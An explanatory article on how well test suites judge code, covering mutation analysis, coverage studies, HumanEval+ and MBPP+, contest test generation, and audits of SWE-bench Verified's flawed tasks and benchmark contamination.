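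Mutation analysis rests on two hypotheses. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that faults are small departures from a correct program. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that detect simple faults also detect most of the complex faults made up of them. If both hold, a suite that kills most mutants should also catch most real faults.

Equivalent mutants are the main practical difficulty. No general procedure can decide whether a mutant always behaves like the original program, so someone may have to examine each surviving mutant by hand. As a shortcut, researchers who study large programs usually treat every mutant that survives the developers' full test suite as equivalent.

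### Do these scores predict fault detection?

The best-known evidence on coverage comes from Inozemtseva and Holmes's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They randomly selected from the developers' tests for five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, to build 31,000 test suites of fixed sizes, such as 3, 10, 30 or 100 tests. They measured three kinds of coverage and used mutants to estimate how well each suite detected faults.

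Among test suites of the same size, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of mutants killed was generally low to moderate, on a scale where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. It was between 0.79 and 0.95 when size was ignored, but larger suites tend to have higher coverage and kill more mutants. Controlling for size lowered the correlation from at least 0.80 to essentially zero for Joda Time, a date and time library. For Apache POI, a library for reading and writing Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still a useful predictor.

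Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share of mutants each suite killed in the code it ran. For the database system HSQLDB, this share had a correlation of −0.35 with coverage when suite size was ignored. Its higher-coverage suites ran a lot of extra code without checking it well. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted a suite's effectiveness little better than line coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find undertested code but is a poor target for test quality.

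One weakness of the study is that it treats mutants that survived every suite as equivalent to the original code. This removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI, and some of those probably were real faults that none of the suites caught.

Other studies had different results. At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported that line coverage strongly predicted mutant detection across 250 Java projects, and that adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, used 357 real faults and found a moderate to strong correlation between mutation scores and fault detection. The correlation remained after they controlled for coverage. But in 2018 Papadakis and colleagues found that it became weak or negligible once they fixed the number of tests.

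Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, tried to explain these contradictions. The group included researchers from three of the four studies. They argue that holding suite size constant answers the wrong question, because developers write tests to exercise features or expose bugs, not to reach a certain number. Both the size and the coverage of the suite grow as a result, so holding one constant hides much of the variation in the other.

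There is also a statistical problem when the outcome is simply whether a suite detects one particular fault. If suites detect it with probability *p*, and the mutation score has a normal distribution, the correlation cannot exceed

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\right)$$

where *z* is the point on the standard normal curve that a fraction *p* of values exceed. The maximum is about 0.8 when *p* is 0.5, and only 0.58 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. In one case, 23 of 6,068 available tests detected the fault. A random tenth of the tests then has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23, so the correlation could be at most 0.56 even if the mutation score were a perfect guide. This objection applies to the study by Papadakis and colleagues, but not directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who correlated coverage with a share of mutants rather than a yes-or-no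 result.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults. They drew existing tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered new code or, in a separate run, killed a new mutant. The tests kept by either method detected more faults than the same number of randomly chosen tests. Selecting by coverage worked at least as well as selecting by mutants until there was no new code left to cover, at which point switching to mutants worked best.

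These studies mostly used tests written by people. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. They gave each model either the buggy method or the corrected one. When the models were given corrected code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also produced tests that detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The result for mutation scores was the same. But these correlations are based on only 13 model settings, and among suites from a single model, the correlations were weak.

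When the models saw buggy code, coverage was almost no help in predicting whether the tests would expose the bug. Mutation analysis could not be used, because it requires tests that pass on the original program, and a test that exposes the bug fails there. Both measures therefore work best on code already known to be correct and are much less useful for judging new code that may be wrong.

Coverage also doesn't measure how much the tests check. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a study by Zhang and Mesbah that found the number of assertions in a Java test suite was strongly correlated with its effectiveness. This fits the four conditions, because adding assertions can improve revealability without running any new code.

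### Mutants as a guide for writing tests

Mutation analysis has traditionally taken a lot of computation, because a large program can have tens of thousands of mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates far fewer mutants and aims them at a particular concern. Engineers at Meta used it to guard against privacy bugs in products such as WhatsApp and Instagram.

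The system, called ACH, starts with a description of an earlier privacy fault. A language model writes a mutant, which is a version of an existing class (a unit of code) with a similar fault. ACH keeps the mutant only if it compiles and passes all the existing tests, so the current suite would miss its fault. The model then checks whether the mutant is equivalent to the original. If they seem to differ, the model writes a new test that should pass on the original class and fail on the mutant, and ACH runs the test to confirm this.

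From 10,795 classes, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent and generated 571 tests that killed mutants. Of those tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that accepted only tests with new coverage would have rejected almost half of them. An earlier Meta tool designed to increase coverage wrote tests for many more classes but killed only 2.4% of the mutants, compared with 15% for ACH.

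Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated, they judged only 36% relevant to privacy, but they often accepted the others for covering an edge case or previously untested code. The acceptance rate therefore reflects how useful engineers found the tests and doesn't show that the tests prevented privacy failures.

Many of the equivalent mutants were easy to recognise. In some, the model had added a comment announcing a bug but left the code unchanged. These comments misled the model when it checked for equivalence, and it identified only 47% of the equivalent mutants in a sample that the researchers examined by hand. Removing the added comments and discarding mutants with identical code raised the share identified to 96%. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses language-model mutants to strengthen SWE-bench's tests.

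ACH's tests have to pass on the existing code, so they protect against later changes that break it. If that code is already wrong, a test may record the wrong behaviour as the expected one.

### Where the expected answers come from

This is one form of the oracle problem. A 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues groups automated oracles by their source. Some come from a specification, and others from indirect evidence, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relationship between its outputs. The simplest rely on the general expectation that a program shouldn't crash.

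The choice of oracle decides whether a test of the "divisible by 4" function can reveal its fault:

| Source of the verdict | Check | Does it catch the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1900 gives False | Yes |
| Earlier version | 1900 gives the same answer as in the last release | Only if the last release was right |
| Known relationship | A year and the year 400 years later give the same answer | No, whichever year the tester tries |
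| Known relationship | A 400-year cycle has 97 leap years | Yes, the function finds 100 |
| No crash | 1900 gives some answer | No |

A test can check that a leap-year function gives the same answer for years 400 apart. Every correct function passes this check, but so do many wrong ones, including a function that always returns False. An incomplete oracle like this causes false acceptances, and running more inputs doesn't help if none of the checks can distinguish the wrong program from a correct one. Checking that a 400-year cycle contains 97 leap years is stronger, but a function that picks the wrong 97 years would still pass.

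A wrong expected answer can do more damage, because it can also make correct programs fail. Zhao and colleagues give the example of `StringUtils.equals`, a method in a widely used Java library that should check whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them as different types. A buggy version returned false when one was an ordinary string and the other a `StringBuilder`, which holds text that a program can modify. Given the buggy code, a language model wrote a test asserting that "abc" stored in these two ways was not equal, but when given the corrected code, it wrote one asserting that they were equal.

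The test based on the buggy code runs the fault and checks the wrong output directly, but it still passes because its expected answer contains the same mistake. If a programmer later fixes the method, the test will fail and make the fix look like a new bug. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models can sometimes write bug-exposing tests from buggy code, though less often than from correct code, and that documentation can help models work out the intended behaviour.

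An oracle can also depend on the program it judges in less obvious ways. Wu and colleagues describe an early evaluation of automated repairs to the PHP interpreter, the program that runs code written in the PHP language. In that evaluation, the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests. A reference solution is more independent, but it can also be wrong, as Liu and colleagues found for some HumanEval tasks. If the same language model writes both a program and its tests, a single misunderstanding of the task can produce both faulty code and tests that expect its wrong output.

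## HumanEval+: many more inputs for the same problems

HumanEval's 164 problems have a median of only 7 tests each, and the minimum is 1. Liu and colleagues report an average of 9.6, but four problems inflate it. These four, including one that asks for the sum of two numbers, have more than 100 tests each because their test code compares the program with the reference solution on random inputs. Without those random tests, the average is 7.3.

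Problem 58 shows what such a small suite can miss. It asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common, and ChatGPT wrote a function that works like this one:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))    # elements in both lists, in order
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function sorts the common elements and then, in its last line, turns the sorted list into a set. Python sets don't keep their elements in order, so the sorting may be lost.

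| Inputs | Right answer | Function returns | Source of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[5,3,2,8]` and `[3,2]` | `[2,3]` | `[2,3]` | HumanEval |
| `[4,3,2,8]` and `[3,2,4]` | `[2,3,4]` | `[2,3,4]` | HumanEval |
| `[6,8,1]` and `[6,8,1]` | `[1,6,8]` | `[8,1,6]` | HumanEval+ |

The first two tests pass because of how Python stores small sets. The standard version of Python gives a small set eight slots and tries to put each whole number in the slot given by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and come out in order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first. Every HumanEval test runs the faulty line, and the function passes them all.

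### How EvalPlus adds tests

Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to find inputs like the third one automatically. They used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+.

EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT for test inputs. Each prompt contains the reference solution, some of the existing inputs and an instruction to produce, for example, difficult inputs or corner cases. Three prompts yield about 30 "seed" inputs per problem. A language model is useful because some problems accept only inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce. But querying ChatGPT for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive.

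The tool therefore makes most of the inputs by changing the seeds. It picks an input at random, alters it in a way that suits its type, and puts the result back in the pool for further changes. It raises or lowers a number by 1, and it removes, repeats or replaces part of a piece of text. In a list, it can drop or repeat an item, or alter one by the same rules, so `[6,8,1]` might become `[6,8,2]` or `[6,8,8,1]`. Liu and colleagues call this type-aware mutation. It changes the inputs, whereas mutation analysis changes the program. With a limit of one hour per problem, it produces about 1,000 more inputs.

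Some of these inputs break the rules of the problem. If a function is meant for positive numbers, the problem doesn't define a right answer for −1, so a correct program may behave differently from the reference solution. Liu and colleagues wrote input contracts for 83 of the 164 problems. These are short checks such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates them.

The remaining step is to find the right answers, which EvalPlus does by differential testing. It runs the model's program and the reference solution on the same input and compares the outputs, which must match exactly except for slight differences in decimal numbers. The program must also finish within a time limit. HumanEval allowed three seconds for all of a problem's tests together, while HumanEval+ originally allowed each test 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever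 was longer. EvalPlus has since relaxed this rule. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) used a version that allows at least four seconds.

The finished suites have 764 tests per problem on average and range from 12 to 1,100.

### Errors in the reference solutions

Differential testing makes tests easy to add because one reference program produces all the expected answers, so nobody has to write hundreds of them by hand. If that program is wrong, the tests will fail correct solutions.

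Several of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. Problem 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid, and its reference solution rejected any date that met this condition:

```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

The condition is meant to catch the 31st of April, June, September and November. But Python groups `and` before `or`, so the condition means "(the month is one of these four and the day is below 1) or the day is above 30". The last part applies to every month, so the function rejects the 31st of any month. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix it.

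None of HumanEval's own tests exposed this error, but EvalPlus generated a test input that did, the date 12-31-1999. If EvalPlus had taken its expected answers from the original reference solution, every program that correctly accepted that date would have failed the test.

Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote the reference solutions for all 164 problems and found 18 defects in the originals by comparing them with the new versions. Ten were logic errors like the one above, five were failures on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were solutions that ran too slowly.

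The rewritten versions needed repairs too. EvalPlus's release notes list corrections to contracts, inputs or reference solutions in several later versions, and problem 32 appears in three of them. As late as November 2026, Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found that the problem's reference solution failed its own tests in Dong's harness.

### Scores and rankings in 2023

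Liu and colleagues tested 26 language models, and almost all of their scores fell. These are some of the results when each model wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most likely next piece of text:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama (34B) | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama (34B) | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |
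| InCoder (6.7B) | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 |

According to the paper's abstract, scores fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on the number of attempts. Those are relative drops, which can look large when a model solves few problems. InCoder had the largest relative drop on this measure, 23.1%, going from 26 solved problems to 20. GPT-4 lost 20 problems, but only about 14% of its original total.

The ranking also changed. ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder and beat Phind on HumanEval, but on HumanEval+ it trailed WizardCoder by only two problems and Phind by six. Neither change appeared when Liu and colleagues sampled programs with some randomness. ChatGPT then stayed well ahead of WizardCoder on HumanEval+, by 62.5% to 54.5%, and Phind was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests. The evidence that weak tests inflated scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they misranked particular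 models.

### Reducing 764 tests to 16

Running hundreds of tests on every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a small subset that would catch nearly as many errors. They first listed what the full suite achieves, such as running a certain branch or exposing a certain wrong program. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly picked the test that covered the most remaining items on the list, until none were left.

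Suppose the full suite for the leap-year problem tests 2023, 2024, 2000 and 1900, and it must catch three wrong programs. One checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, one treats every century year as an ordinary year, and one always returns False. The test for 2000 catches the last two, so the algorithm picks it first. It then picks 1900 to catch the remaining program and drops the other two tests.

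Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of list of what a smaller suite must preserve: the branches the full suite runs, the mutants it kills, and the wrong programs by other language models it catches. GPT-4 had written 20 programs that passed HumanEval's tests but failed the full HumanEval+ suite, so its score on each smaller suite shows how many of those 20 that suite caught.

| Tests chosen by | Tests per problem | GPT-4's score | Wrong programs caught, of 20 |
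|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval's original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Mutants killed | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ suite | 764 | 76.2% | 20 |

Coverage added fewer than two tests per problem, because running a branch again with different data doesn't increase coverage. The `[6,8,1]` test for problem 58 is valuable only because of the order in which three numbers come out of a set. Mutants did better, but a language model's mistakes often differ from the small changes that make a mutant. A wrong program from another model contains a mistake that models really make, and different models tend to make the same ones. If one of these programs turns a sorted list into a set, the algorithm has to keep a test that catches the mistake.

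The comparison was fair to GPT-4 because Liu and colleagues left out each model's own programs when they chose the tests for that model. But they chose the tests to catch mistakes made by models available in 2023, so a later model with new kinds of errors could pass the 16 tests and fail the full suite.

### MBPP+

EvalPlus applied the same method to MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems with three tests each. MBPP+ has about 35 times as many tests, an average of 105 per problem according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026).

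The selection of problems changed more than once. MBPP already had a cleaned-up subset of 427 problems, and according to EvalPlus's leaderboard notes, 399 of those passed a check by hand. In April 2024 EvalPlus removed another 21 as broken, leaving 378, and told users to expect scores about four percentage points higher. A model that had solved 280 of the 399 problems, none of them among the 21, would rise from 70% to 74%. An increase of that size therefore suggests that models had been failing nearly all of the 21 and losing points because of faults in the benchmark.

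The earlier clean-up by MBPP's creators also missed some errors. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) lists six of the 427 problems as having bugs in the reference function or the tests.

### Programming contests

Contest problems need stronger test suites than HumanEval's because the problems are harder and solutions also have to be fast. Contest sites have good tests but don't publish all of them. Codeforces, one of the largest, cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters, so a dataset built from its pages lacks the big inputs that expose slow programs.

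*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) measured the effect by taking 50 problems that its model had "solved" from each of several datasets and examining one accepted program per problem by hand.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted program was wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
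| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% |

These figures give the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. They depend on the model as well as the tests. For CodeContests, the model had up to a million attempts at each problem, which gave it many chances to produce a wrong program that happened to pass. On HumanEval, 20 of GPT-4's 145 accepted programs were wrong, or about 14%, less than half the share that the AlphaCode researchers found with a much weaker model.

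The improvement in CodeContests came from adding tests and dropping problems whose tests were still inadequate. The researchers randomly altered existing inputs, ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. The final 4% was two wrong programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Nearly half of the accepted programs were still wrong or too slow, since small random changes rarely produce the large inputs that a slow program can't handle.

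The new tests also introduced many false rejections. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the tests on solutions that CodeContests lists as correct, and in 35 of 122 problems at least one of these solutions failed. Some of the altered inputs broke the rules of the problem, for example by using zero where the description specified a positive number. Thirty programs can produce the same output for such an input even though other correct programs handle it differently. In other cases the problem had several right answers and the test accepted only one.

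In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on a much larger scale, using 1.72 million human contest submissions with known verdicts. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, CodeContests' tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. Tests that reject nearly everything also accept very few wrong programs, so a low false-acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the tests are good.

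To build better tests, Wang and colleagues had language models write three programs for each problem. A generator produces inputs, a validator checks that they follow the problem's rules, and a checker decides whether an output is acceptable. Suppose the problem is to order a list of jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. The validator rejects any input in which two jobs depend on each other, because then no order works. The checker accepts any order that respects the dependencies, since there may be far too many correct answers to store.

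Wang and colleagues ran their validators on CodeContests' generated tests and found that only 67.1% were valid. They then counted the problems in each dataset whose tests reliably accepted correct submissions and rejected wrong ones. CodeContests+, with an average of 25 tests per problem, had over 80% more of these problems than CodeContests, which averaged 101 tests. Valid inputs and a suitable checker mattered more than the number of tests. Adding tests still helped, and with 98 per problem, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many reliable problems as the original.

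The validators aren't perfect, because a language model can overlook a rule in the problem description, and Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to detect that.

Later work targets particular errors more directly. *AutoCode* (2025) combines every possible small input, large random inputs, and inputs designed to make slow programs exceed the time limit. *CodeHacker* (2026) generates tests meant to break wrong submissions. It refined the validators and checkers again before measuring the results, because weak checkers had been giving false verdicts.

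### HumanEval+ in 2026

The best models now solve nearly all of HumanEval+. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.2% for Claude Opus 5, 94.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 92.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first two scores differ by less than one problem out of 164. Scores are much further apart on the paper's own benchmark of business tasks, where Claude Opus 5 leads with 66.5%.

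At this level, a few bad problems can determine which model ranks first. Contamination is also a concern because the problems have been public since 2021, and adding inputs doesn't make them new. EvalPlus's leaderboard relies on model providers to avoid contamination.

Some of the remaining failures are ordinary bugs. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) tested five recent models on 24 HumanEval problems and found errors in 3–12% of their first attempts. Most were simple logic mistakes, such as a loop that stops one number too early.

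Other failures happen because the description doesn't say what the program should do. Usami and colleagues found that some programs failed the added tests for problems 50 and 151 because the wording was vague, for example about whether 1.0 counts as an integer. A programmer could reasonably answer either way, but EvalPlus treats whatever the reference solution does as correct. Extra inputs can make this problem worse, because a suite with hundreds of altered inputs is much more likely to include 1.0 than a suite of ten ordinary tests.

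Dong's study suggests that such cases are common among the programs that only the added tests reject. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote two solutions to each of 540 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and 110 of its programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Dong had other models review these programs without seeing the hidden tests. Models from the first three families missed 57 of the 110 completely. For 44 of those 57, two AI raters agreed that the problem description did not settle the answer that the hidden tests required. They agreed on this for 68 of all 110 programs.

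This is weaker evidence than a review by people would be. One of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study, and the ratings reversed an earlier classification of the same programs. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* describes HumanEval's problems as well specified. That is compatible with Dong's finding, because Dong looked only at programs that had already passed the visible tests. Those tests catch most simple mistakes, so unclear cases make up a larger share of what is left. Dong also included MBPP, and 11 of the 12 MBPP problems that another paper had called ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory had rejected programs.

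Fixing problems like these requires correcting the description, the reference solution and the tests together. *CodeAssay* (2026), a separate Python benchmark, did this for 135 tasks. It increased the number of assertions from 814 to 1,242 and removed tests that no correct program could satisfy. When it regraded 1,890 existing programs, 83 that had passed now failed and 87 that had failed now passed. The audit changed 9% of the verdicts but raised the overall pass rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

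## SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: when tests reject correct code

HumanEval+ was built mainly to catch wrong programs that the original tests accepted. SWE-bench's tests often make the opposite error and reject correct patches. The developers who originally fixed each bug wrote these tests to check their own fix, not to grade someone else's.

### How a merged fix becomes a task

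Developers on GitHub usually submit a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a project's maintainers can discuss, revise and merge into the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests.

Jimenez and colleagues ran each pull request's new tests twice, first on the old code and then with the rest of the pull request added, to find the fail-to-pass tests. They dropped pull requests that had no such test or that caused installation or runtime errors. This left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in 40.

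The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the issues average 195 words. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so a single test often determines whether a patch counts as solving the issue. The median number of pass-to-pass tests is 51.

Jimenez and colleagues saw it as an advantage that models could find solutions different from the merged one. But the tests often restrict that freedom. They may call a function that the same pull request created, or compare an error message word for word. This works in the original project, where the tests and the fix arrive together, but a programmer who has only the issue can't know the function's name or the exact message. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, likewise explains that developers write these tests to "validate a specific change", not to judge every possible solution.

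### The 2024 screening

OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that an option called `copy` had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. A programmer might reasonably respond by making the option work. The developers instead decided to phase it out, and the fail-to-pass test requires a warning with a particular 20-word message. The developers settled on that wording in a discussion that isn't given to the model.

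To find tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject reasonable solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question or reported another major problem.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% in total, so at least 31% of the tasks were flagged for both problems. OpenAI kept 500 of the about 540 tasks that remained, including as many as possible that would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. Only 45 of the 500 would take that long.

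OpenAI's GPT-4o had a best score of 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified. Verified's larger share of easy tasks may explain part of the increase. But scores were also higher on Verified when comparing tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest groups. This suggests that many of the tasks removed by the screening were unfair, not just hard.

Verified quickly became the standard way to compare coding systems. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries on Verified's public leaderboard by September 2025, most of them from companies. The top score was 76.8%.

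### A gap in the screening

The 2024 campaign screened for vague issues and unfair tests, but it did not systematically screen for weak tests. Under the heading "False Negatives", OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asks annotators whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests. It has no question about whether a wrong solution could also pass.

The reviewers could mention weak tests under "other major issues". OpenAI's announcement gives easily gamed tests as an example of such an issue, but the instructions do not. A reviewer who followed the instructions closely could give a very weak test the best possible rating.

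In one of OpenAI's own examples of a good task, a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, crashed when a user gave it the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test checks that the function handles this expression. The reviewer gave the test a 0, the best rating, because any correct fix would pass it. But a patch that handled only this expression would pass it too. Because the instructions never asked about tests like this, the screening could leave them in the benchmark.

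### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

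They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Their tests must accept at least one solution, but they may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

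The tests for the task pylint-4551 require a particular implementation. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program, pyreverse, that draws class diagrams. In the issue, a user asks for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. If a class declares `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show `a : String`.

The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing it:

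```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`. If a model puts the same logic in a function with another name, or adds it to an existing function, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error. None of the tests in the file run, so the patch fails before the harness checks any diagrams.

The tests for the task sympy-18199 check features that its issue doesn't mention. The issue concerns the SymPy function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which finds numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function omits the answer 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ are both divisible by 17.

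But the merged pull request resolved three issues and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The task description comes from only one of those issues, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix but failed the tests for the other two issues. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a newer collection of tasks, avoids this mismatch by excluding pull requests linked to more than one issue.

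Both tasks had passed the 2024 screening, even though the instructions warned reviewers about tests that rely on a new function name. OpenAI noted at the time that the reviewers weren't necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed. A name in an import line is easy to overlook, even with three reviewers. The 2026 reviewers had an advantage because OpenAI gave them only tasks that a strong model had trouble with.

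### Why estimates of the error rate differ

Eight months before the audit, Epoch AI had published a much lower estimate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) wrote that they were confident only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid.

Applying that 35% rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 30 flawed tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain reached 10% by assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved. They also judged strictly, counting one task as invalid because its tests covered negative minutes when the issue mentioned only negative hours.

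OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it examined more tasks. But if 35% of its 138 tasks had been flawed, the total would have been about 48, or just under 10% of the benchmark. The rest of the difference is because OpenAI's reviewers found flaws in a larger share of the tasks they examined. They may have noticed more flaws because at least six of them reviewed each task, or they may have used a different standard.

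METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed project maintainers 31 AI-written patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found valid patches for only one of those tasks.

| | What people examined | How they chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 tasks | Top five systems had all failed | 14 invalid |
| OpenAI | 138 tasks | o3 did not solve them consistently | 82 flawed |
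| METR | 31 failed patches from 27 tasks | A small sample from three projects | 1 task with a valid patch |

METR's result is consistent with OpenAI's. METR counted only valid patches, but a task can have unfair tests even if the patch that failed them was also wrong. One task out of 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. METR's sample came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which left out Django, a web framework that accounts for nearly half of Verified.

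None of these figures is a direct measurement for all 500 tasks. OpenAI's 82 is the best lower estimate because it comes from the most thorough review and requires no assumptions about the tasks that weren't reviewed.

### When a model remembers the fix

Contamination can help a model meet requirements that the task description leaves out. SWE-bench's code, issues and merged fixes are public, and half the tasks in Verified date from 2020 or earlier. A model's training data may therefore include the fix itself or later versions of the project that contain it.

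In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing tasks from before 2023 with later ones. When Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, received the files it needed to edit, it solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. Most other models also showed little difference. The researchers considered this promising, but the models solved so few tasks that a modest effect would have been hard to see.

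OpenAI found clear signs of memorisation in 2026. It had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task in Verified, for up to 15 turns each, and adjust its approach based on their answers. GPT-5 had access to the reference solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that the prompts hadn't revealed too much.

All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only a Django task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recalled the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code verbatim. These examples show that the models had seen some of the fixes, but not how much this raised their scores.

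The task django-14725 shows how prior knowledge of a project can help a model pass. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and decided to implement it. A programmer working only from the issue and the old code would have had to guess the name.

Unfair tests can therefore raise the scores of contaminated models. Suppose two models each solve 376 of the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not find flawed. One solves none of the 82 flawed tasks, while the other has memorized enough to solve half of them. Their overall scores are 75.2% and 83.4%, and the difference comes entirely from memorization.

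OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A table by Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. With only 25 failures out of 500, that model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks. Contamination could explain these passes, but a model can also sometimes guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code. Either way, a pass on these tasks is poor evidence of programming skill.

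OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. In OpenAI's tests, Pro showed fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

### What SWE-Bench Pro changed

Deng and Da, at the data company Scale AI, designed Pro to have harder tasks, less contamination and fewer false rejections. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. Pro excludes such small edits, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files.

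The tasks come in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Code bases | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
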